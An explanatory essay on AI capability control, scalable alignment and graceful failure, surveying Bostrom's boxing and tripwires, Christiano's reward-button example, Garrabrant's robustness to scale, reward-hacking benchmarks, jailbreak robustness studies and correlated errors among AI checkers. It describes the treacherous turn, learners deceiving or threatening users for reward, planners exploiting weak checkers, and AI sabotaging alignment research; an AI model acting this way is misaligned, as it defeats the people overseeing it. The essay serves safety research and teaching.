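# Capability control in AI safety, and alignment methods that scale and fail gracefully

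## What capability control is

Capability control means making an AI system safer by limiting what it can do, whatever its aims. A language model that never learned how to make a virus more lethal can't explain how to do it, and a program on a machine with no network connection can't easily copy itself elsewhere. The main alternative is to shape the system's aims so that it wouldn't do these things even if it could. Developers of large models currently do both, mostly in the same stage of training, and much of the debate over AI safety is about how far either approach can be relied on alone.

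A system is aligned when it pursues the objectives that somebody intended for it, and misaligned when it pursues others. Authors differ on whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term developer-alignment, because a system that follows its developer's intentions may refuse a user's instruction. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from whether it would use those abilities to undermine human control (its propensities).

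Capabilities are hard to measure because a model's ordinary behaviour can hide them. What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can simply read a list of skills off them. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it has. A better-worded prompt is sometimes enough, but sometimes the model needs tools, such as a program that runs the code it writes, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Evaluators use elicitation to find out what a model can do. Attackers also elicit capabilities, in order to use them, so a clean test result is weak evidence of safety if the evaluators tried less hard than attackers will.

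### Bostrom's division

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into capability control and motivation selection. He was writing about AI that far exceeds people in general reasoning, and he approached its control through what economists call the principal–agent problem. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates that problem with a busy person who hires an agent to find and buy a house. The agent won't live there, mostly wants the fee, and knows things the buyer doesn't, such as how many houses he really visited. The problem is familiar and has familiar remedies when it arises between the people who pay for an AI project and the engineers who carry it out, but it is new between the engineers and the finished AI.

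Bostrom thinks developers cannot safely trust a system just because it has behaved well for a while. A system whose plans its makers would dislike might hide them until it was too strong for anyone to resist, and then act on them. He calls this the treacherous turn. He therefore looks for methods that do not depend on a good track record and that developers can put in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

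He lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few approved channels. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it gains more from cooperation than from defiance. Stunting limits the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Tripwires are tests, possibly secret ones, that shut the system down when they detect signs of danger.

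Danaher's IEET summary describes a dilemma in stunting an AI system. Too much stunting reduces it to ordinary dumb software, but a system that is stunted too little can get around the restrictions. Restricting its data also limits the system less than it seems to, since a sufficiently sharp reasoner might infer a great deal from a dataset that nominally covers only peptide chemistry.

Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) describes four ways to do this. Developers could write the right rules or goals in directly, give the system a procedure for working out the right goals, or start with a being whose motives are already decent, such as a human, and make it more intelligent. They could also give the system goals so modest that it has no reason to leave a small domain, which Bostrom calls domesticity. Domesticity helps show how motivation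 selection differs from capability control. If a question-answering machine stays in a sealed room because the walls hold, that is capability control, but if it stays because its goals give it no reason to leave, that is motivation selection. An outside observer could not tell the two machines apart unless a wall failed.

Incentive methods fit this classification less well. Danaher, writing for the IEET, found the category confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. His complaint is fair. In the incentive method he finds most interesting, the AI works for cryptographic tokens from its overseers, so someone must first build an AI that wants tokens.

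According to *Superintelligence 20*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom regards capability control as a short-term measure and thinks people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. One reason is that human restraints would have to hold against an AI better than humans at finding flaws in them. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise. In this reconstruction, only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover, because a superintelligence will probably see ways of manipulating the world that its keepers don't.

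*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, points out that boxing, stunting and tripwires hold back a superintelligence without giving anyone a way to use it fully, so a less careful developer can overtake a careful one with an unrestrained system. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

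Some early readers doubted that control would be so hard. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting the AI's power, at the power station if necessary, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expected engineers to keep reprogramming any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both objections depend on the operators noticing the trouble while they can still act on it, which they don't in a treacherous turn.

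### Hard limits on present-day models

By 2026 the term had moved from hypothetical superintelligence to the models that companies deploy. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines capability control as a set of interventions that set and enforce limits on a model's behaviour. They inhibit or erase particular capacities so that these "cannot be elicited in either benign or adversarial use cases". A model fails this strict standard if it refuses to help with a pathogen when the user asks plainly, but helps when the user claims to be setting an exam.

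Bostrom was concerned about a system that acts against its makers. Siddiqui and colleagues share this concern to a degree, and mention models that conceal their real reasoning, but the adversary in most of their examples is a person who rewords a harmful request, plants instructions in text that the model will read, or retrains a model whose weights are public. A single gap may be enough to lose everything to a hostile superintelligence, but making a capability harder to reach does some good against human misuse even if a few determined people still reach it. Siddiqui and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that removing knowledge from a large model is futile.

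They distinguish three layers at which a developer can impose limits. The earliest is the training data. A model's abilities come mainly from what it trained on, so developers can filter out dangerous documents, assemble a corpus by hand, or generate artificial text that covers only what they want the model to learn. Data control depends on finding nearly all the material that produces a capability. If developers miss too much of it, they have to retrain the model on a corrected corpus, which is very expensive.

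The next layer is the model itself. Siddiqui and colleagues include refusal training, in which the model learns from examples of declined requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. They also include unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular material, and adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model and trains it to withstand the attacks that worked. These methods can often work when the developer has only some of the bad material, but anyone who has the model's weights can reverse the effect by training it further.

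The last layer surrounds the finished model. It includes standing instructions, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Most of these don't work every time. Information-flow control labels each piece of incoming information by how trustworthy it is, and can then bar the model from, say, operating a bank account based on an untrusted web page. In some cases this amounts to a guarantee, provided the labels are right. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these protections, which is one reason the paper recommends that developers combine all the layers.

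Much of this corresponds to Bostrom's list. Input and output filters are a kind of boxing, monitors resemble tripwires, and removing material from the corpus is stunting. Refusal training is closer to what Bostrom calls motivation selection, because it changes a model's disposition but leaves it able to comply. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish capability control from alignment by its goal, and acknowledge that many alignment methods serve both. Refusal training is not capability control in the stricter sense of limiting what a system can do whatever its motivations.

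### Suppression and removal

A developer can suppress a dangerous capability or remove it. Suppose a model can give working advice on making a pathogen more lethal, and its developer trains it to refuse. This suppresses the capability. Ordinary users see only refusals, but the knowledge is still in the weights, and an attacker may get it back with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning. Removal means the capability is absent, so an attacker would need about as much effort to teach the model the subject as to teach it from scratch. This would be the case if the relevant material never entered the training data and the model couldn't piece it together from what it did learn.

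By this test, most existing methods suppress capabilities rather than remove them. Siddiqui and colleagues put everything that acts on a running system in that category, along with standard training on demonstrations and preferences. Data filtering and some unlearning methods might actually remove capabilities, though Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that supposedly unlearned knowledge can leave traces and come back. They also say that current benchmarks often fail to detect such latent capabilities. No test can yet certify that a capability is gone rather than just not showing up, so confidence in a claim of removal depends on how hard people have tried to elicit the capability.

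### The case for a separate goal

Developers usually treat capability control as a part of alignment. Siddiqui and colleagues think this is a mistake, chiefly because alignment depends on what people want from a model, which varies with context. An explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a context, typically by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. A hard limit applies whatever the context, so detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal would be off limits to students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Siddiqui and colleagues also worry that people who see capability control as a by-product of alignment will look for it mainly in training and neglect what they could do with the deployed system.

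The "alignment tax" is the development time, computing power and lost performance that come with aligning a model. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control accounts for most of the lost performance, and their argument about the tax depends on this conjecture. Their evidence is over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, but this evidence is weak. They acknowledge that current practice mixes alignment and capability control training so thoroughly that the source of the loss is difficult to isolate. Over-refusal also comes from refusal training, which counts as capability control only because they classify it that way. Someone who classified it as alignment could use the same evidence to argue that alignment accounts for most of the loss. One could train the same model with and without each kind of training and compare the results, but the paper reports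 no such experiment.

One objection to capability control is that a fully aligned system needs no hard limits, since it would withhold the pathogen advice on its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* supports a version of this, treating a perfectly developer-aligned system as controllable. But it doesn't treat alignment as necessary for control, because strong enough safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control. A footnote adds that researchers dispute whether any measures can be strong enough for highly capable systems.

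Siddiqui and colleagues reply that context-sensitive alignment will always be vulnerable to careful reframing, so security needs an absolute prohibition as a backstop. They add that spreading the work across several layers should reduce performance less than relying on training alone, though this too is an expectation rather than a measured result.

The reply only partly answers the objection if the objection assumes perfect alignment. A perfectly aligned system would know that people lie to it, and might well adopt flat refusals in the few areas where one mistake could be catastrophic. Hard limits would then be a product of good alignment. Setting them also requires some of the judgement about context that they were supposed to replace, because the same virology is used for vaccines and weapons. The reply is much stronger when applied to the alignment that developers can actually achieve.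 Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training, so a model's good aims don't protect against someone who holds its weights. Keeping a capability out of the model offers some protection against that person, to the extent that the capability is really missing.

Methods that work on an AI's capabilities and methods that work on its aims can both be judged by whether they scale and whether they fail gracefully. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* lists scaling as one of six components of an AI safety goal. A method scales if it keeps working, without new insights, as systems become more capable. It fails gracefully if a small fault in the method or the system causes only a small amount of harm.

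## What it means for an alignment method to scale

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed scalability as the main criterion for an alignment method. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, an essay hosted on Arbital, he calls an approach scalable if it keeps working at least as well, and preferably better, as AI improves. (By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want, which is closer to alignment than to capability control.) He worried about methods that work very well now but become less reliable over time. For example, a system that learns from its users' feedback depends on users being able to understand what it did and judge it reliably, which becomes less safe to assume as the system improves.

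A companion essay, Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, qualifies the definition. Capability can increase in different ways, so it only makes sense to ask whether a method can handle a particular kind of progress. Christiano would like methods that handle every kind, but he starts with progress that is easy to foresee, such as faster computers and better optimisation procedures. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, he considers the limiting case of a learner that always picks the output with the highest reward. A method that fails in this case was relying on the learner's limitations.

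Christiano finds it implausible that people will stop getting better at designing rewards, and he guesses that doing nothing special about alignment would work out, given how AI will actually develop. He studies less fortunate possibilities for the same reason that an engineer at a car company works on safety features even though the finished car will obviously include every reasonable precaution.

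Christiano also allows for some adaptation, because hardly any algorithm carries over to very different conditions unchanged. He would be happy with a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a fixed amount of effort to apply to each new problem. A method fails to scale when keeping it working requires discoveries nobody has made yet, or an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with all other AI research.

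### Unsafe methods and uncompetitive ones

Christiano's Arbital essay describes two methods that could be acceptable for weak systems but would not scale. In one, the user asks a reinforcement learner for something and, if the result is good, presses a button that gives the learner reward. If the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can't tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent, so the button rewards plans that look good. The learner also pursues the reward itself rather than the user's approval, and if it is capable enough, it may get more reward by deceiving or threatening the user.

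The other method trains a car to copy human drivers. An expert drives while the car records its sensor readings and the expert's actions, and a model learns to predict what the expert would do next. Christiano assumes for argument's sake that this produces decent driving, but it will never be much better than a human's, however good the learning system is. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a faithful copy adds the same pointless delay. A system that learned directly to avoid crashes and arrive quickly could eventually outperform the copy.

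The reward button becomes dangerous as the learner improves, whereas the imitating car stays about as safe as before but people will prefer something else. Christiano (2017), in slides that share the essay's title, *Scalable AI control*, therefore asks for an aligned version of each AI design that is nearly as efficient as the original and stays so as the ingredients of AI improve. Without one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how close the aligned version came to the original's efficiency.

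Later papers made this distinction explicit. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) evaluates proposals on competitiveness as well as alignment. It considers whether producing the AI this way is competitive and whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction and counts a proposal as failing on performance if other AI systems would easily outcompete the resulting system. The imitating car fails on performance, as a boxed or stunted system might. Rules can help with this kind of failure, for example by requiring every car to use the slower method, but they don't help when a learner has found how to exploit its reward button.

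Researchers have begun to test whether stronger models do more reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports Christiano's worry. In one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and the paper's measure of it rose from 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) to 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

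*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It gives coding agents a set of visible tests, then runs hidden ones. Strong and weak models alike scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for more capable models, though even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, but did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

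These benchmarks measure cheating on programming tasks but not manipulation of users, which is the more alarming part of Christiano's example. Comparing released models is also a poor test of scaling, because developers keep changing how they train them. A newer model may cheat less because its developer worked hard on the problem, and a method that needs new ideas for each generation isn't scalable. The comparison of model sizes is a better test, but it covers only one environment.

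### Scaling up and relative scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguishes several ways a method can depend on how capable a system is. A method is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to defeat it. Robustness to scaling down concerns systems that are weaker than the method requires. To test for robustness to scaling up, Garrabrant imagines that the system has fully maximised whatever it is optimising for, and asks what happens. Suppose developers reward a system for one thing, and add restrictions so that the best way to achieve it has a side effect they want. A stronger system finds a way around the restrictions, and the developers lose the side effect.

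Training with a reward button is not robust to scaling up, because a learner that really maximised its reward would take control of the button. Imitation is robust, since a perfect imitation of a human driver would be no more dangerous than the human. But it would also have the human's slow reactions. A method can therefore be robust to scaling up without being scalable in Christiano's sense, which also requires it to stay useful.

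Garrabrant's test is severe, because no real system maximises anything completely, and a method that breaks only at the limit might work for every system anyone builds. He still worries about such methods because he thinks AI is early on an S-shaped curve of capabilities, where large differences can come quickly. But he accepts that robustness is very difficult to achieve, and that developers may have to rely on methods without much of it and be careful not to push their systems too far. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may already be becoming less effective, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

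A method is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on two parts of a system being about equally capable. Garrabrant gives the example of a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the planner improves and the checker doesn't, the planner may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is harmful but looks better to the checker than any good plan. The planner draws $N$ plans at random and the system carries out the one that the checker ranks highest. A harmful plan wins whenever at least one turns up, and the probability of that is

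$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{N}.$$

A planner that searches 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one that fools its checker. The chance rises to nearly 10% with 10,000 plans and 99.995% with a million, even though the checker is no worse and harmful plans are no more common. To reduce the risk to 0.1% with a million plans, the developers would need a checker that only one plan in a billion can fool.

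This calculation assumes that a plan which fools the checker beats every good plan. Matters are different if the checker only passes or fails each candidate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works this out for a model that solves mathematics problems. If the model is right with probability $\alpha$, and the checker passes every correct solution and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the wrong ones, then the share of passed solutions that are wrong is

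$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\epsilon}.$$

If a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad solutions and the model is right half the time, about 1% of what passes is wrong. If the problems are so hard that the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of what passes is wrong. These proportions don't depend on the number of attempts, but the number still matters, because on very hard problems a large search can turn up rare passes that a smaller one would never have produced. Checking therefore gets easier when the model's average attempt improves, but harder when the model only searches more. This illustrates why Christiano wants to know which kind of progress a method has to handle.

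Experiments have found that more search can make results worse, though usually less severely than in the invented example. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a language model wrote many solutions to each problem and a second model chose among them. Performance improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. The paper attributes the decline to wrong solutions that the second model rated highly.

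*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weak checker and a strong one. The weak checker agreed with a reference panel's verdicts 76–82% of the time, and the strong one 92%. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended.

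Choosing among more candidates with a flawed checker can still improve safety slightly on average. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots for which a model proposes several possible actions and an imperfect checker picks one. Over all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect checker would have lowered violations to 4.5%, so the imperfect one missed most of the possible reduction. In one group of tasks about human safety, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%, but the paper picked out that group because it showed more of this harmful effect.

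The invented example may also be too optimistic, because it keeps the checker's blind spot the same size. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them, and found that the mistakes of stronger writers were harder to catch. Weak models reveal their mistakes by contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

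In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Adam Shimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as scaling up. He saw no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially when developers train them in the same way. He agreed that the question was worth asking, and in his later post *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* he wrote that relative scale, "while less intuitive, still made sense".

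Shimi is right that some designs keep their parts well matched, and developers can often measure whether they have. But two models with the same training needn't be equally good at different jobs. Extra intelligence may help more with hiding a flaw in a plan than with finding it, or the reverse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that overseers and the systems they oversee can gain skill at different rates as general capability rises. A designer who relies on matched parts therefore has to show that they will stay matched at the tasks they perform.

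### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Christiano's guess that doing nothing special might be enough is partly testable. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models become harder to fool just by getting bigger. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Even tiny models do well on most of these tasks, which allows a fair comparison across a thousandfold range of sizes. A seventh task tested whether safety-trained Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests.

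The attacks added a short string of text to the input. One tried random strings, while two others, GCG and BEAST, searched for strings that would push the model towards the wrong answer. For the classifiers, the attack success rate was the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 also varied by task. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, calls the effect weak in a talk titled *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. He says that for a task like spam, making models about a thousand times larger cut the attack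 success rate from about 90% to 10%. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that larger Qwen2.5 models took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak, which means getting them to drop their safety training.

Howe and colleagues found that results were more predictable on the attackers' side. Attack success rose smoothly with the amount of computing power used, against every model they tried. So if a model withstands today's best attack, we still know little about how it will do against the same attack with more computing power.

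Larger models did seem more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of attack and retraining cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power overall. They also resisted attacks better than smaller models when the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the input instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the string at the beginning.

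For a model of any given size, attackers had the advantage, because if the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. But this advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

That is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the trend had under 12 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from classifiers. The attackers were people running search algorithms, whereas Garrabrant was mainly thinking of an AI that finds its own way around a restriction. The paper also notes that it did not test other defences, such as separate filters, and that more efficient forms of adversarial training might favour the defender. Still, the experiments count against relying on size alone. Adversarial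 training looks more promising by Christiano's standard, since developers can apply the same procedure to each larger model without a new insight. However, the failure with strings at the beginning means that they must also anticipate the kind of attack.

### How long a method has to last

A method that fails to scale might still work until people have something better. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take this view in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, writing that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several steps up in scale, and leave more powerful systems for later.

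This rests on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities won't leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. AI systems that do AI research might speed up progress enormously, but the approach would still work as long as tests on one generation gave enough warning about the next and people (or AI systems helping them) could react in time.

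The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers a more specific stopping point, an AI that is as good at alignment research as the best human experts. People would align that AI, then use its work to align stronger ones. He argues that this can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and is probably much easier. The strategy can fail if people can't tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good, though he is more hopeful about work that they can check by experiment or formal proof. It can also fail if the AI sabotages its work, or if developers don't give a trustworthy AI researcher enough time or computing power before capabilities advance further.

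It seems reasonable to use a method with a known limit if there's time to replace it, since demanding that every method work for arbitrarily capable systems would rule out much that is useful now. But this strategy doesn't meet the part of Christiano's standard that rules out relying on future discoveries. It also requires developers to notice when a method is approaching its limit, which they may fail to do even if progress is gradual. In the invented example of the planner and checker, the risk of a harmful plan rises from 0.1% to 1% to nearly 10% as the search grows tenfold at each step. The developers would notice this rise only if they had some other way of recognising harmful plans, because these are the plans that look best to the checker.

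## What it means for an alignment method to fail gracefully

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it keeps some of its function when parts of it break. According to TechTarget's *graceful degradation*, the purpose is to prevent catastrophic failure. A computer system may get slower or lose features, but it keeps running. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* applies the idea to services with too many users, which keep running with reduced speed or accuracy until the load falls.

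When an alignment method fails, it should preserve safety rather than continued service, since an AI that keeps working with slightly wrong goals may do more damage than one that stops. arc42's *graceful degradation*, an entry in a catalogue of software qualities, counts even a complete stop as graceful if the system stops in a way that protects people, property or data.

One of three faults an alignment method may have to survive is that the system is weaker than the method assumes. A commenter on Garrabrant's post about robustness to scale compares such a system to a guard dog that bites a police officer because it doesn't understand uniforms. The bite is an abrupt failure, but if the owner keeps the dog on a leash until he has looked at the visitor, the same ignorance leads only to barking. An AI could likewise wait for approval before it acts.

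People may also carry out the method imperfectly. Suppose a developer filters documents about pathogens out of the training data but misses 1% of them. If the missed documents are randomly scattered, the model may pick up some facts but no usable procedure, which is a graceful failure. If they include a complete protocol, the model may learn most of what the developer wanted to keep from it.

The system may also be stronger than its developers intended. Suppose a sealed computer can contain a mediocre hacker, but the program inside turns out to be an excellent one. The failure is graceful if the program reads a few files it shouldn't and a monitor shuts it down, and abrupt if it reaches the internet and copies itself elsewhere, where the seal no longer restrains it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that limited systems should stay safe even if they turn out smarter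 than intended. A method that is robust to scaling up wouldn't fail this way, but another commenter on Garrabrant's post warns that properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude.

### Stacked predictions of human judgment

Garrabrant illustrates scaling down with a system that does only what it predicts people would approve of. If its predictions are perfect, it never does anything they would reject. He doubts that anyone can make such a system work when it is too weak to predict people well, but thinks it might be possible to make it fail gracefully.

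A hard decision may take more thought than one person can give it, so the system might predict one person's conclusions, then predict what a second person would make of them, and so on. Errors can multiply along this chain until the system is pursuing "some seeming random goal".

If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, then the probability that 100 predictions in a row are all right is

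$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

If errors are independent, a system that is right 99% of the time on each prediction has about a 0.004% chance of making 1,000 predictions without an error. To have a 99% chance of making even 100 predictions without an error, it would have to be right 99.99% of the time on each one.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on whether later steps rely on it. If the 100 predictions settle separate small matters, the system makes one small mistake on average, which is a graceful failure. If the predictions form a chain, a mistake at step 12 becomes a premise for the remaining 88 steps, and the result may be a plan that no real person would accept. The system could still be very good at carrying out that plan, since predicting people and carrying out plans are different skills.

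Language models have failed abruptly on long chains of much simpler steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell sharply to zero with more disks.

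Meyerson and colleagues got a system of language models through more than a million moves without an error. They asked for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $k=4$, the chance of getting a million moves right is about 99%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 16%. Voting removes random errors but makes systematic ones worse. If a model consistently overestimates what people would approve of, voting will tend to select the overestimate even when some of the model's guesses are better.

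### Checking that a component is good enough

Some people worry less about scaling down than scaling up. One commenter on Garrabrant's post saw no strong reason for concern if developers can verify by experiment that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail.

This is a reasonable policy when tests are easy to run and resemble the system's real work, but even then a component can pass a test and still be too weak. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write versions of a missile-defence program from a single specification. They kept the 48 versions that passed all 200 random tests, then ran each on a million more random inputs. Of these, 27 never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1% of the time. A program with that failure rate has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

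The chain of 100 predictions needs an error rate below one in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, a tester has to see about 30,000 successes without a failure. That is easy for a program whose outputs a computer can check. But for predictions of human judgment, a person has to supply the right answer each time, which is hard for decisions that take more thought than one person can give.

### Flawed systems and flawed methods

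Adam Shimi, who had doubted that relative scale was fundamental, was also slow to see the value of robustness to scaling down. At first he saw it as a criticism of methods that work in the limit of a perfect AI, when nobody had a method that came close to working even there. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), which he wrote as part of his work at Conjecture, an AI alignment company.

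Shimi also applies the standard to reductions, or arguments that alignment will be solved if some narrower problem is solved. One such argument is that if interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, let researchers understand everything an AI was thinking, they could catch every problem before it did any harm, perhaps with an automatic supervisor. Critics usually reply that complete interpretability is impossible or will take too long. Shimi grants for the sake of argument that complete interpretability would be enough, and asks what happens if it is merely very good. The argument then fails, because the part that researchers can't see may be the part that matters. He concludes that people should work on other approaches in parallel, though he doesn't think this makes interpretability research less valuable.

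Shimi makes the same point about the claim that aligning one AI with one person would be enough to align many AIs with many people, since the aligned AI could work out the rest. That might be true if the AI pursued its user's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what the user would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It is much less plausible if the AI just does what its user asks without killing anyone. Shimi expects people to achieve this modest kind of alignment long before the ambitious kind, and notes that most defenders of the argument are working on the modest kind.

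A commenter objected that he had changed the meaning of the term, because Garrabrant was concerned with an imperfect AI, whereas incomplete interpretability is a flaw in the method. The commenter could imagine a method that copes with an imperfect AI, but found it hard to see how one could cope with its own flaws, and asked for an example.

Shimi agreed that there was a difference, but replied that Garrabrant's case involves both faults. The AI does most of the predicting, so if it predicts people badly, the alignment method is flawed too. His version of the standard extends this to cases in which people carry out the method. He also distinguished a flawed method from one that falls short of its strongest possible form. As an example of the latter, he gave interpretability tools that can't reveal everything but can, together with a mathematical account of deception, show whether a model will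 turn out deceptive.

The distinction is useful, but the example only partly answers the commenter. These tools need to detect less than perfect interpretability would, but they still have to work within that narrower range. If they miss the one sign of deception that matters, the failure can be just as abrupt. One way to cope is to have another safeguard that catches it.

### Redundant safeguards

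In engineering, defence in depth means using several protections in case some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it, and Anthropic's "bumpers" plan also relies on several chances to catch a misaligned model.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, and a failure gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of failures get through. If they all miss the same failures, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

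Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose that 2% of dangerous failures get past all three for a common reason, and that the safeguards are otherwise independent. To miss 10% overall, each must miss about 8.2% of the remaining failures, so together they miss

$$0.02+0.98\times 0.082^3\approx 0.0205.$$

That is about 2%, or 20 times the figure for full independence. Adding more safeguards with the same blind spot can't bring it below 2%.

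Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, because one way to make a program reliable is to have several teams write it separately and let the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents. Two or more of the 48 versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several agents.

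Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single version failed 10,469 times. But that version accounts for more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it. At the 95th percentile, voting lowered failures only from 429 to 419.

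A larger study found less benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure fell below 30%.

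Using a different model to check an AI's work may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Developers who use one AI to check another should therefore not assume that the models' errors will stay as independent as they are today.

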